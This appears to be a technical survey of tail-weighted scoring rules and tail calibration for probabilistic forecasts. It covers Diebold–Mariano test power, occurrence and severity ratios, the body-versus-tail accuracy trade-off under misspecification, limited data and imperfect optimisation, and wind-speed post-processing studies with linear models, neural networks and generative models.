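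Two forecasts that err in opposite directions can get the same expected score. Taillardat and colleagues derive the expected CRPS when both outcomes and forecasts follow generalised Pareto distributions. In one of their settings, one outcome in a thousand exceeds about 10. By their formula, a forecast that puts this threshold at 4 and another that puts it at 21 can both have an expected CRPS of 0.68. The best possible is 0.58, so the score shows that both forecasts are wrong, but it doesn't show which one underestimates extreme outcomes and which overestimates them.

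### Does weighting help to compare two forecasts?

The Diebold–Mariano test is the usual way to check whether chance could explain a difference between two forecasts' average scores. It divides the average difference by its standard error. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

Lerch and colleagues questioned whether weighting a score increases a test's power. They drew outcomes from a normal distribution and compared the correct forecast with a heavier-tailed Student $t$ distribution of the same mean and variance. Following an earlier experiment by Diks and colleagues, they chose each sample size so that about five outcomes would fall beyond the threshold, which meant 5,000 cases for a threshold that one outcome in a thousand passes. Tests with weighted scores seemed to gain power as the threshold became more extreme, but the samples were also growing, and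 the ordinary log score did at least as well on the same data. In one-sided tests at extreme thresholds, the log score had much higher power than the weighted scores.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate compares how probable each makes the whole dataset, which is equivalent to taking the difference between their total log scores. Weighting discards part of that evidence. Lerch and colleagues also compared two wrong forecasts that differed only above zero, and again found no systematic gain from weighting.

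Holzmann and Klar reply that these experiments leave out the case weighting is meant for, where a forecast is good in the tail but poor elsewhere. They compared two forecasts of a normally distributed outcome. One was correct above zero and too heavy-tailed below it, and the other was the reverse. The two are equally wrong over the full range, and with 100 cases, tests using ordinary scores favoured the first only about 2.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Tests using weighted scores focused on positive outcomes favoured it much more often. At very high thresholds, however, the conditional likelihood score lost its power because too few outcomes remained.

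The censored likelihood score provably gives the most powerful one-sided test among scores that ignore differences outside a chosen region.

Their data on Deutsche Bank shares show the same kind of cancellation. Over 1,525 days, they compared two models of daily returns, one with a symmetric Student $t$ distribution and one with a skewed version. The ordinary log score showed no clear difference, with a test statistic of −0.39. On the 30% of days with the largest losses, the censored likelihood favoured the skewed model, with a statistic of 2.38. For gains, the statistic was −1.93, in the direction of the symmetric model but just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. But 30% of 1,525 days is over 450 outcomes, far more than a test of rare failures would have.

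An analyst who wants to know which of two complete models is true should use all the data, but one who would accept a forecast that is poor on ordinary days if it is good on severe ones needs a score weighted towards severe outcomes.

### Measuring tail calibration

A score ranks forecasts, but it does not show whether a forecast's stated risks are reliable. Allen and colleagues check this in the tail by splitting the forecast into the chance of passing the threshold and the distribution of outcomes beyond it.

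For the chance, they divide the number of outcomes that passed the threshold by the number the forecasts implied:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\#\{i:\,y_i>t\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-F_i(t)\big)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understated the risk. For the severity, they take each outcome beyond the threshold and compute

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

the probability that the forecast gave to a milder outcome, given that the threshold was passed. If the forecasts have the severity right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that severe outcomes were worse than forecast.

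The combined ratio puts the two together:

$$\hat R_t(u)=\frac{\#\{i:\,y_i>t,\ z_i\le u\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-F_i(t)\big)},\qquad 0\le u\le1.$$

If forecasts are tail-calibrated, a plot of $\hat R_t(u)$ against $u$ follows the diagonal. The formal definition requires this in the limit, as $t$ approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, the analyst picks a threshold $t$ high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave some data. The largest distance between the curve and the diagonal summarises tail miscalibration in one number.

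Suppose 10,000 forecasts each give a 0.1% chance of an outage beyond the threshold, and 15 such outages occur instead of ten. The occurrence ratio is 1.5. If only five of the 15 have $z_i\le0.5$, where about half should, then $\hat R_t(0.5)=5/10=0.5$. This point is on the diagonal, although the outages were both more frequent and more severe than forecast. The problem is visible at $u=1$, where the curve reaches 1.5. Allen and colleagues therefore advise examining occurrence and severity separately when the curve leaves the diagonal. The excess of outages is still weak evidence against the forecasts, since 15 or more would occur 8% of the time if the forecast chance were right.

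Neither the severity check nor the occurrence ratio is enough alone. A forecast that makes every severe outcome five times too likely passes the severity check, because the shape of its tail is right. A forecaster who states the right chance on average but gives the high-risk forecasts on the wrong days gets an occurrence ratio of 1, even though the forecasts understate severity when an extreme outcome occurs.

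In their paper on tail calibration, Wessel and colleagues prefer to multiply the occurrence ratio by the quantiles of the $z_i$, which they argue is easier to interpret and better suited to training.

### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

The usual calibration check pools the values $F(y)$ from all cases, so opposite errors can cancel. Allen and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On a random half of the days, the forecaster spreads the forecast evenly from −1 to 1, and on the other half from 0 to 2. The first forecast gives values of $F(y)$ between 0.5 and 1, and the second gives values between 0 and 0.5. Together the values spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the forecaster passes the check.

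At a threshold of 0.99, which the outcome passes 1% of the time, the forecast chance is 0.5% on the low days and 50.5% on the high days. The average is 25.5%, so the occurrence ratio is about 0.04.

A stricter form of calibration does carry over to the tail. If outcomes follow each forecast distribution whenever the forecaster issues it, they also follow its upper part. But this stricter calibration is hard to verify when forecasts differ from case to case. Calibration in the tail also doesn't imply calibration overall, because a forecast can be exactly right above a threshold and badly wrong below it.

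A model can score better than another overall and still have worse-calibrated tails. Allen and colleagues corrected 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe with two statistical models, both trained on the CRPS. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tails were much too light, while the other model's were far closer to calibrated. Neural networks with equal CRPS can also differ in tail calibration.

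A test of severity rejected the better model at thresholds of 5 and 10 mm, with p-values of 0.00 and 0.01. At 15 mm, the model passed the severity test but narrowly failed the occurrence test, with a p-value of 0.04. These tests probably exaggerate the evidence against the model, because they treat all the forecasts as independent even though neighbouring stations share the same storms.

Tail calibration is also a poor measure of how informative a forecast is. The climatological forecaster is tail calibrated despite issuing the same long-run distribution every day. Allen and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into groups by what was known beforehand and checking each group separately. In a simulation with a million cases and three groups, the climatological forecaster passed the overall check but failed within the groups. This approach needs many severe outcomes, since ten split across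 three groups would leave only about three in each.

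## When emphasis on the tail must cost accuracy elsewhere

The true distribution is best under both a proper tail-weighted score and the unweighted score, so a model that reaches it does not have to trade accuracy in ordinary cases for accuracy in severe ones. The trade-off appears when a model does not reach that distribution because it has the wrong form, it has too little data, or its training stops before it finds the best parameters.

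### When every score selects the same model

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution for every input, and misspecified otherwise. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that when a model is well-specified, the expected slope of any proper score with respect to the parameters is zero at their true values. Under standard conditions, the parameters with the lowest average score approach the true ones as independent cases accumulate. With unlimited data, every strictly proper score therefore selects the same distribution.

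This also holds for some losses that are not scoring rules. In their paper on tail calibration, Wessel and colleagues add a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss. The penalty is zero for the true distribution, so adding it to a well-specified model's loss does not change the best parameters.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves a similar result for ranking forecasters. All proper scores rank two forecasters the same way if both use correct models, neither model has estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score. The information condition can fail even when both models are correct, because one forecaster may know more about moderate failures and the other about severe ones. In Patton's comparison of US inflation forecasts, Federal Reserve staff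 beat professional forecasters on squared error, and the professionals beat consumers, but the order changed under losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

### One parameter for two chances

An example shows how a misspecified model forces a choice. Suppose a use of a system causes at least moderate harm with probability 0.10 and severe harm with probability 0.04. A modeller assumes that a use causes at least moderate harm with probability $q$, and that this harm becomes severe with the same probability $q$. The model must then forecast $q$ for at least moderate harm and $q^2$ for severe harm.

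The score is the Brier score for moderate harm plus $w$ times the Brier score for severe harm, which is proper for any fixed $w$. With unlimited data, training minimises the expected excess over the true forecast,

$$(q-0.10)^2+w\,(q^2-0.04)^2,$$

and the best $q$ solves

$$q-0.10+2wq\,(q^2-0.04)=0.$$

| Weight $w$ on severe harm | Forecast of moderate harm (truth 0.10) | Forecast of severe harm (truth 0.04) | Unweighted excess score |
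|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.011 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 0.023 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.188 | 0.035 | 0.0078 |
| Without limit | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.0100 |

With equal weights, the model forecasts moderate harm well but understates severe harm by almost three quarters. A weight of 50 brings the severe forecast close to the truth but nearly doubles the moderate forecast, and the unweighted excess score rises about ninefold. The weighted excess score, which the weighted training is meant to reduce, falls from 0.041 to 0.009.

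No proper score could avoid this trade-off. Between $q=0.10$ and $q=0.20$, every increase in $q$ improves the severe forecast and worsens the moderate one. Outside that range, moving $q$ towards it improves both forecasts. The weight only determines where $q$ falls within the range.

A second parameter removes the conflict. If $p$ is the probability of moderate harm and $r$ is the probability that it becomes severe, the model forecasts $p$ for moderate harm and $pr$ for severe harm. It reaches 0.10 and 0.04 with $p=0.10$ and $r=0.40$ for any positive $w$. But the weight on moderate harm must also be positive. If only severe harm counts, $p=0.50$ and $r=0.08$ score equally well, because their product is also 0.04. De Punder and colleagues accept such ties outside the range of interest, but they can leave even a well-specified model with poor forecasts of the body of the distribution.

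A misspecified model doesn't always create a trade-off. If a model had a free parameter for moderate harm but always forecast 0.02 for severe harm, it would be wrong about severe harm at every weight, and changing the weight would not affect its accuracy. In the escalation model, the trade-off arises because a single parameter controls both forecasts.

The same reasoning applies to models whose forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes vary with the inputs. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) notes that, as data accumulate, a misspecified model approaches the best forecast it can make under the score used in training. In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) find that the choice of score can make no difference if the data satisfy certain symmetry conditions, but they consider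 these unlikely in practice.

### A mixture that cannot be right everywhere

Wessel and colleagues simulated one forecast that is calibrated overall and another that is calibrated in the tail. The outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where $\mu$ is drawn uniformly from −3 to 3. The first forecast is an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 with equal probability. Its errors cancel in the ordinary calibration check but not in the tail. The second forecast is correct above $\mu$ but twice as spread out below it. The tail begins at 3.23, roughly the 95th percentile of outcomes. Since $\mu$ never exceeds 3, the tail is always above $\mu$, where the second forecast is correct.

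The model is a weighted average of the two forecasts, and its only parameter is the weight $a$ on the first. Fitting the model by log score to 100,000 simulated outcomes gave $a=0.72$. The mixture's average log score was 1.52, against 1.53 for the first forecast alone and 1.58 for the second, but it was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As Wessel and colleagues increased a penalty for overall miscalibration, $a$ moved towards 1. When they instead penalised tail miscalibration or added the censored likelihood score, $a$ moved towards 0. At $a=0$ the model has the correct tail, but its log score is 1.58.

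No value of $a$ produces the true distribution, which would score about 1.42. Neither the sample size nor the optimiser can explain this loss of accuracy, because 100,000 cases are plenty for estimating one parameter and the search is simple.

### How the model is wrong matters too

Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, varied the misspecification. They simulated financial returns and fitted a model in which each return is normal and its variance depends on the size of the previous return. They trained it on 1,000 returns, forecast the next one, added that return to the training data and repeated this 5,000 times. One version used the log score, and another used the censored likelihood score for the lowest 10% of returns.

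In the first setting below, the model matches the process that generated the data. In the others, the true variance also depends on its own past value, and the shocks follow a Student $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. Martin and colleagues report scores for which higher is better, so their signs are reversed here.

| True shocks | Lower-tail score, log-trained | Lower-tail score, tail-trained | Log score, log-trained | Log score, tail-trained |
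|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, model correct | 0.376 | 0.377 | 1.510 | 1.512 |
| $t$, 30 degrees of freedom | 0.525 | 0.524 | 2.532 | 2.563 |
| $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.533 | 0.530 | 2.517 | 2.563 |
| $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.568 | 0.520 | 2.335 | 2.752 |
| $t$, 3 degrees of freedom, model mean fixed at 0 | 0.568 | 0.565 | 2.335 | 2.329 |

When the model is correct, tail training makes almost no difference. When the true tails are much heavier than the model's, it improves the lower-tail score by 0.048 but worsens the log score by 0.417. It also makes forecasts of the upper tail much worse, with the score for the highest 10% of returns worsening from 0.574 to 0.960. With milder misspecification both effects shrink, but the gain shrinks faster. At 30 degrees of freedom, the lower-tail score improves by only 0.001 while the log score worsens by 0.031, so tail training is hard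 to justify for a model that is only slightly wrong.

In the last row, the model's mean is fixed, and tail training barely improves accuracy in the target tail or reduces it elsewhere. When the mean was free, the model could fit very low returns by moving the whole forecast downwards, which made it less accurate in the other tail. Giving the model one more parameter therefore created a large trade-off, although enough of the right flexibility would remove it. Similarly, in the escalation example, the weight has no effect with no free parameters, creates a trade-off with one, and creates none with two.

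Tail training can still be worthwhile on real data, where few modellers expect their model to be exactly right. In *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019) replaced the likelihood in Bayesian updating with scores aimed at the tail and applied the method to returns on the US dollar index and the S&P 500. Their volatility models were too simple for either series. The tail-focused versions gave more accurate loss limits in every case, meaning that losses exceeded the limits at a rate closer to the intended one. In Martin and colleagues' stock-index data, the gains were slightly larger for single models than for combinations of models, which are usually more flexible.

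### A correct model with too little data

A trade-off can also appear when the model is correct. In the simulated-mixture experiment, Wessel and colleagues could identify only the centre with the CRPS and only the tail shape with the threshold-weighted CRPS. The true values of both parameters were among the candidates, so both scores have their lowest expected value there, but the averages over 1,000 outcomes did not show this. Training on either score alone would leave the parameter it can't identify largely to chance.

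The weighted score ignores the forecast's shape in the centre because censoring reduces everything below the 90th percentile to a single total probability. The shape of the tail, however, affects only a small part of the ordinary CRPS. Wessel and colleagues could have avoided some of the noise by using more than 250 random draws to represent each candidate.

Large-sample theory gives the size of this noise. For a model with one parameter $\theta$ and $n$ independent cases, the formula that Dawid and Musio give becomes

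$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{J}{nK^2},$$

where $J$ is the variance of the score's slope at the true parameter and $K$ is the average curvature. A flat score (small $K$) or a noisy one (large $J$) gives an unreliable estimate. For the log score, $J=K$, and $1/J$ is the smallest large-sample variance that a standard estimator can have per case if the model is correct. *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules* (2017) notes that $J$ and $K$ generally differ for other scores.

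Wessel and colleagues suggest that a weighted score can estimate the tail more efficiently even when the model is correct. Their experiment supports this when the weighted score is compared with the ordinary CRPS. In large samples, however, no score can estimate even the tail of a correct model more efficiently than maximum likelihood.

Outage lengths that follow an exponential distribution show how much a tail-weighted fit can lose. Suppose the mean is one hour and the modeller knows the form of the distribution but not the mean. The ordinary log score uses every outage length in full, while the censored likelihood uses only those above the threshold $t$ and the number below it. Relative to the ordinary fit, the information per case is

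$$e^{-t}+\frac{t^2}{e^t-1}.$$

If one outage in ten passes the threshold, the tail-weighted fit needs about 1.5 times as many cases to estimate the mean equally well. If one in a hundred passes, it needs 4.5 times as many, and if one in a thousand passes, about 20 times as many.

Here the emphasis on the tail makes the tail forecast worse as well. With 10,000 outages and a threshold that one in a thousand exceeds, the ordinary fit's estimate of the chance of exceeding it is typically off by about 7%. The tail-weighted fit's estimate is off by about 31%, hardly better than ignoring the model and counting the ten or so outages that exceeded the threshold.

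The tail-weighted fit can be the better choice if the exponential form is slightly wrong. Suppose the ordinary fit misstates the chance of a severe outage by 20%, however many cases it uses. The tail-weighted fit matches that chance much more closely in large samples, and becomes more accurate than the ordinary fit at roughly 23,000 cases. With fewer cases, its noise adds more error than it removes by reducing bias.

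*Radial Tail Repair* (2026), which corrects the tails of generative models after training, describes a similar trade-off in choosing the threshold. Lowering the threshold provides a larger number of severe cases to learn from but makes the standard mathematical approximation to the tail less accurate.

### A good solution that training misses

Even with a suitable model and enough data, an optimiser can stop at parameters that don't minimise the loss. The two-parameter model of harm can be changed so that training adjusts the forecasts of moderate and severe harm directly, starting from zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each forecast by a fixed step size times the slope of the loss. With $w=1$ and a step size of 0.5, both forecasts become correct in one step.

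With $w=50$, the slope for severe harm is 50 times as steep, and any step size of 0.02 or more makes that forecast jump back and forth without settling. At a step size of 0.01, the severe-harm forecast reaches 0.04 in one step, but the moderate forecast is only 0.033 after 20 steps and 0.098 after 200. Someone who stopped at 20 steps would see a large trade-off that further training would almost eliminate. An optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter could avoid the delay.

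Neural networks add another difficulty, because different training runs can end at different solutions. Wessel and colleagues trained the same network on the same wind data 100 times using the ordinary CRPS, varying only the random starting weights and the randomness in the optimiser. The runs had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, yet some had reasonably well-calibrated tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. Choosing a run with a good tail would therefore sacrifice very little accuracy in the body of the distribution. Making that choice requires severe cases from outside both the training and the final test data, since with only a few such cases the best-looking run may just be lucky.

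### Telling the causes apart

A modeller can learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time and measuring the loss in the body again.

| Cause | Add flexibility | Add data | Change the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified model | Loss disappears if the new parameters let body and tail move separately | Loss levels off above zero | Little change |
| Too little data | Loss may grow | Loss shrinks towards zero | Little change |
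| Imperfect optimisation | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Loss shrinks |

The optimiser is the easiest to check, because the first test needs no new data. The modeller scores both the ordinary and the tail-weighted model on the training cases, using the weighted loss. If the optimiser has worked, the tail-weighted model must do at least as well as the ordinary one, because training could have chosen the ordinary model's parameters. If it does worse, the modeller can train for longer, try other random starts, or begin the weighted run from the ordinary solution. Even if the model passes this test, both runs may have missed a better solution.

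If the tail-weighted model scores better than the other model on the training cases but worse in the tail on new ones, it has probably fitted the peculiarities of a few severe outcomes. One can test whether more data reduces the problem by training both models on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and comparing them on the same held-out cases. In the UK wind study, the problem faded when the data came from more stations.

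Testing whether the trade-off comes from the model's form is harder. A trade-off that remains after one parameter is added may still come from the form, because the parameter may be the wrong one, as the free mean was in the simulation by Martin and colleagues. At the other extreme, a network large enough to fit every training case perfectly can minimise the loss however the cases are weighted, so the weighting may have little effect.

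A good tail forecast is weak evidence that the model has learned about the tail. In one experiment in *Radial Tail Repair*, a trained generative model's far tail closely matched that of a control without a trained network, so the model's well-calibrated tail probability seemed to come mostly from the starting distribution and the sampling method. Comparing a model with such a control can reveal when this happens.

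The causes also interact. A modeller with only a few severe cases may keep a model simple because estimates of extra parameters would be too noisy. The trade-off then comes from the model's form, but the lack of data led to that form, and the modeller may need more severe cases before a more flexible model can help.

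## How large the trade-off was in linear, neural and generative forecast models

Three wind-speed studies have measured the trade-off on real forecasts. In each, a statistical model converts the output of a physics-based weather model into a probability distribution for the wind at a weather station, which meteorologists call post-processing. The statistical models range from linear ones with eight parameters to neural networks that generate samples of possible wind speeds, so the studies also provide some evidence on whether flexible models lose less accuracy at ordinary wind speeds.

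### Linear models at 124 UK stations

The outcome-weighted experiment on UK winds was a preliminary to a larger one, in which Wessel and colleagues trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS instead. They used the same two-day-ahead forecasts and the same kind of model. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the 18 weather-model runs, and let $d$ be the day of the year expressed as an angle. The centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the normal forecast distribution are

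$$\mu=a_0+a_1m+a_2\sin d+a_3\cos d,\qquad \log\sigma=b_0+b_1s+b_2\sin d+b_3\cos d.$$

They also tried a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. They divided the stations into four groups by wind climate and fitted the eight parameters once per group, so that each fit included enough extreme winds. The threshold was the 80th or 90th percentile of past wind speeds at each station. The 90th percentile was 5.7 metres per second for the inland group as a whole and 12.3 for the most exposed coastal group.

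With the threshold at the 90th percentile, tail training improved the threshold-weighted CRPS on the test data by about 1.3% on average, compared with training on the ordinary CRPS. It worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.64% with the normal distribution and by 2.85% with the logistic distribution. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, the average gain was about 0.8% and the loss was also smaller. Losses grew almost linearly with gains across the four groups, both distributions and both thresholds. The gain was largest at inland stations and smallest at the most exposed coastal stations.

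The loss below the 90th percentile must have been larger than 3.64%, because the ordinary CRPS also covers thresholds above that percentile, where the forecasts improved. If the upper thresholds make up a tenth of the average CRPS, for example, the loss below them is about 4.2%.

Brier scores at single thresholds show where the forecasts improved. The table gives the skill of two tail-trained models relative to the CRPS-trained one, using the normal distribution.

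| Percentile at which the forecast is scored | Trained at the 80th percentile | Trained at the 90th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70th | −0.62% | −3.34% |
| 80th | −0.26% | −1.93% |
| 85th | 0.14% | −0.97% |
| 90th | 0.52% | 0.10% |
| 95th | 0.52% | 0.27% |

The model trained at the lower threshold did better in every row, including the two highest. The same was true with the logistic distribution, where training at the 90th percentile produced no gain at any of the five thresholds. The 1.3% gain on the threshold-weighted CRPS therefore probably came mostly from winds beyond the 95th percentile. The calibration results fit this explanation, because the tail-trained model was about as well calibrated as the others near the 90th percentile but had much better tail calibration at higher thresholds.

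Wessel and colleagues also fitted the models by maximum likelihood, and these versions did worse than the CRPS-trained ones on both the ordinary and the weighted score. With this much data, maximum likelihood should have done about as well if the models had the right form, so this result suggests that at least part of the trade-off came from their form.

### The choice of threshold and the amount of data

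Wessel and colleagues also trained four models with thresholds at the 60th, 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles. They scored each one by threshold-weighted CRPS at thresholds from the bottom of the wind range to the 99th percentile. Each model did well at and near its own training threshold. The higher the training threshold, the more accuracy the model lost at low wind speeds. The skill of all four models fell near the 99th percentile.

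On this measure, training at a lower threshold also produced smaller gains for the strongest winds. By the Brier scores in the table, however, training at the 80th percentile gave better forecasts of whether winds would exceed the 90th and 95th percentiles. Both results can be right, because a Brier score at the 95th percentile depends only on the chance of exceeding that one speed, while the threshold-weighted CRPS also covers every higher speed. Someone who closes a bridge at a fixed wind speed might therefore do better with a training threshold somewhat below that speed, but there is more reason to set the threshold high if losses keep growing with the wind.

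In the experiments with random subsets of stations, tail training needed more stations to improve the weighted score when the training period was one year instead of 21 months. In small subsets where that score did not improve, tail calibration generally still did. A modeller with little data may therefore get more trustworthy risk estimates from tail training without a better overall score for extreme winds.

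### Mixing the losses

Training on the tail alone is the most extreme option. Wessel and colleagues also trained on the mixed loss, which adds $\gamma$ times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS. This limits the trade-off on the training data. Let $C_\gamma$ and $T_\gamma$ be the average CRPS and threshold-weighted CRPS of the model trained with weight $\gamma$, so that $C_0$ and $T_0$ belong to the ordinary model. If the optimiser finds the minimum, then $C_\gamma+\gamma T_\gamma\le C_0+\gamma T_0$, and therefore

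$$C_\gamma-C_0\le\gamma\,(T_0-T_\gamma).$$

On the training data, the ordinary score worsens by at most $\gamma$ units for each unit of improvement in the tail score. A small $\gamma$ keeps this worsening small relative to the tail improvement, while training on the tail score alone sets no limit on it. The guarantee does not extend to new data, where a model may become less accurate in ordinary cases without improving in the tail.

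The limit is loose at $\gamma=20$, but the mixed loss still helped considerably. With the normal distribution, the model kept nearly all the gain in the tail score, and its CRPS worsened by 1.58% instead of 3.64%. With the logistic distribution, CRPS worsened by 1.75% instead of 2.85%. In the most exposed coastal group, training with the mixed loss gave a better tail score on the test data than training for that score alone.

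This last result makes sense because the ordinary part of the loss uses all the observations, which stabilises the estimates when few wind speeds exceed the threshold. Wessel and colleagues found that training on the tail score alone could produce badly wrong models when the threshold was very high and little or no data lay above it. The mixed loss avoided this.

### Averaging two forecasts

The second remedy leaves both losses alone. Wessel and colleagues trained one model on the ordinary CRPS and another on the threshold-weighted CRPS, then averaged their forecast distributions:

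$$F_{\text{avg}}=\lambda F_{\text{body}}+(1-\lambda)F_{\text{tail}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.6$, the average kept most of the tail gain and avoided most of the CRPS loss. A simple split would have kept only 40% of each, which for the normal distribution means a gain of about 0.5% and a loss of about 1.5%. The average does better because errors in the forecast probabilities count by their squares. Expanding the square in the definition of the CRPS gives

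$$\text{CRPS}(F_{\text{avg}},y)=\lambda\,\text{CRPS}(F_{\text{body}},y)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CRPS}(F_{\text{tail}},y)-\lambda(1-\lambda)\int\big(F_{\text{body}}(x)-F_{\text{tail}}(x)\big)^2dx.$$

The last term is never positive, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the simple split. The same identity holds for the threshold-weighted CRPS if the integral starts at the threshold. The more the two models disagree, the more averaging helps. Averaging also widens the forecast distributions, which Wessel and colleagues think explains part of the CRPS improvement.

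With suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the two remedies gave very similar results. Averaging is more convenient for a forecaster who expects to change the balance between body and tail, because changing $\lambda$ doesn't require refitting the model, as changing $\gamma$ does. Wessel and colleagues also let $\lambda$ depend on how far the weather model's forecast was from the threshold, so that the tail-trained model could get more weight on windy days. In simple experiments, this did not do substantially better than fixing $\lambda$ at 0.6.

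### Tuned weights in the Netherlands

*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) compared linear models and neural networks on the same data. The data were two-day-ahead forecasts from the Dutch weather service for 44 stations, covering October to March in the years 2015 to 2019. Each forecast came from a single run of the weather model, so it gave no measure of its uncertainty. The linear models used five quantities from that run, including wind speed, air pressure and humidity. The neural networks were convolutional, a type designed for data on a grid, and also used the forecast winds around each station.

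Instead of an all-or-nothing threshold, Hakvoort and colleagues gave the CRPS a smooth weight,

$$w(x)=c+\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The weight rises from $c$ at low wind speeds to $1+c$ at high ones. Here $\mu$ sets the wind speed at which it is halfway up, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually it rises. Because $c$ is positive, every wind speed keeps some weight.

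Hakvoort and colleagues chose the three values by running a search of about 200 trials for each type of model. They scored each trial on held-out training data, using the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12 metres per second, roughly the 95th percentile. The two scores conflicted, so each search produced a set of compromises in which no setting was better than another on both. They picked the following weights from these sets. The last column is calculated from the formula.

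| Weight | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $c$ | Weight at 15 m/s divided by weight at 5 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharp, tuned for linear models | 8.84 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 51 |
| Gradual, tuned for linear models | 7.05 | 2.41 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| Tuned for networks | 5.42 | 7.82 | 0.92 | 1.3 |

The trade-off was strong for linear models. Hakvoort and colleagues measured it by Brier skill relative to a linear model trained on the ordinary CRPS. An all-or-nothing weight at 12 metres per second improved forecasts of winds above 15 metres per second, but at lower speeds the skill fell as far as about −50%. The sharp tuned weight reduced both the gain and the loss, and the gradual weight left the model close to the CRPS-trained one. Tuning let the modeller choose how much accuracy at lower speeds to give up for better forecasts of strong winds, but it did not remove the trade-off.

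The size of the gain for extreme winds is uncertain. Hakvoort and colleagues report it as up to about 20% in one place and 2.5% to 10% in another. Only about 1% of the training observations exceeded 15.4 metres per second, and the test results became very uncertain above 15 metres per second.

### Networks that improved without a visible loss

The best networks showed no such trade-off. Up to 12 metres per second, networks trained with the tuned weight had about the same Brier scores as those trained on the ordinary CRPS. Above 12 metres per second, they had a skill of about 5% relative to the ordinary networks. Both were equally well calibrated. Hakvoort and colleagues call the finding surprising and say that others should check whether it holds elsewhere.

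Each of these results is for the average forecast of ten networks. Single networks with identical settings varied so much between training runs that comparing them could mislead. The average forecast varies less, and its CRPS is never worse than the average CRPS of its members, by the same argument as for two models. The linear models were not averaged in this way.

The comparison also changed both the weight and the distribution. The tuned version that improved on extremes used a mixture of a normal and a log-normal distribution, while the ordinary version used only the normal. Hakvoort and colleagues did not include a network with the mixture and the ordinary CRPS among their final models, so the gain may not come entirely from the weight. They report that the choice of distribution made little difference elsewhere. Among linear models trained on the CRPS, those with heavier-tailed distributions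 did slightly better at low and moderate wind speeds and worse at extreme ones. Under the all-or-nothing weight, all the distributions performed about the same above 15 metres per second.

The networks did not consistently use the mixture's heavier-tailed part for strong winds. Some relied on one distribution for all extremes, some on the other, and some gave both about equal weight everywhere. Hakvoort and colleagues suggest that noise may be the cause, because they estimated the loss from random samples of each forecast, and such samples contain few extreme values. Their data were also ten-minute average winds, which a normal distribution may fit better than it would fit gusts.

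Hakvoort and colleagues swapped the weights to test whether the networks avoided the trade-off because they were flexible or because their weight was almost flat. A linear model trained with the networks' weight was nearly identical to one trained on the ordinary CRPS, with a maximum gain of about 2%. Networks trained with the sharp weight did substantially worse than ordinary networks at nearly all wind speeds and matched them only around 15 metres per second.

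Despite the networks' flexibility, a strong emphasis on the tail made them less accurate in the body of the distribution without improving them in the tail. Hakvoort and colleagues infer that networks need information from moderate winds to correct forecasts of extreme ones. Overfitting is another possible reason. It was already a problem for the networks, and giving moderate winds very little weight leaves even fewer useful observations for the same number of parameters.

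Relative to a forecast based only on past winds at each station, the networks with either loss performed best for winds up to 12 metres per second. From 12 to 17, the networks with the tuned weight were best. Above 17, the linear model with the all-or-nothing weight was best, despite its very poor forecasts of ordinary winds. The differences above 17 are based on few observations, but there is no sign in them that the networks had made the specialised linear model redundant.

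Replacing the linear model with neural networks improved the Brier score by 10% to 15%, more than the gain of about 5% at high wind speeds from tuning the weight in the loss. Finding that weight took many training runs, so Hakvoort and colleagues advise first considering whether the computing time would be better used on a better model.

### A penalty on tail miscalibration

In their paper on tail calibration, Wessel and colleagues returned to the 124 UK stations with forecasts for three days ahead. They set one threshold of 12.5 metres per second for all stations, which is about the 97.5th percentile of all the observed winds, and compared three types of model:

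- **Linear models**, like those in the earlier study, with the normal distribution cut off at zero.
- **Regression networks**, which keep that distribution but use a small neural network to set its centre and spread.
- **Generative models**, in which a neural network turns random noise and the weather forecast into a possible wind speed. Repeating this 250 times gives a sample that serves as the forecast, so the model does not assume a particular distribution.

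Each type of network was trained 100 times from different random starts. When trained on the ordinary CRPS, all three types had miscalibrated tails. Even the generative models, which can produce a tail of almost any shape, failed to calibrate it in all 100 runs.

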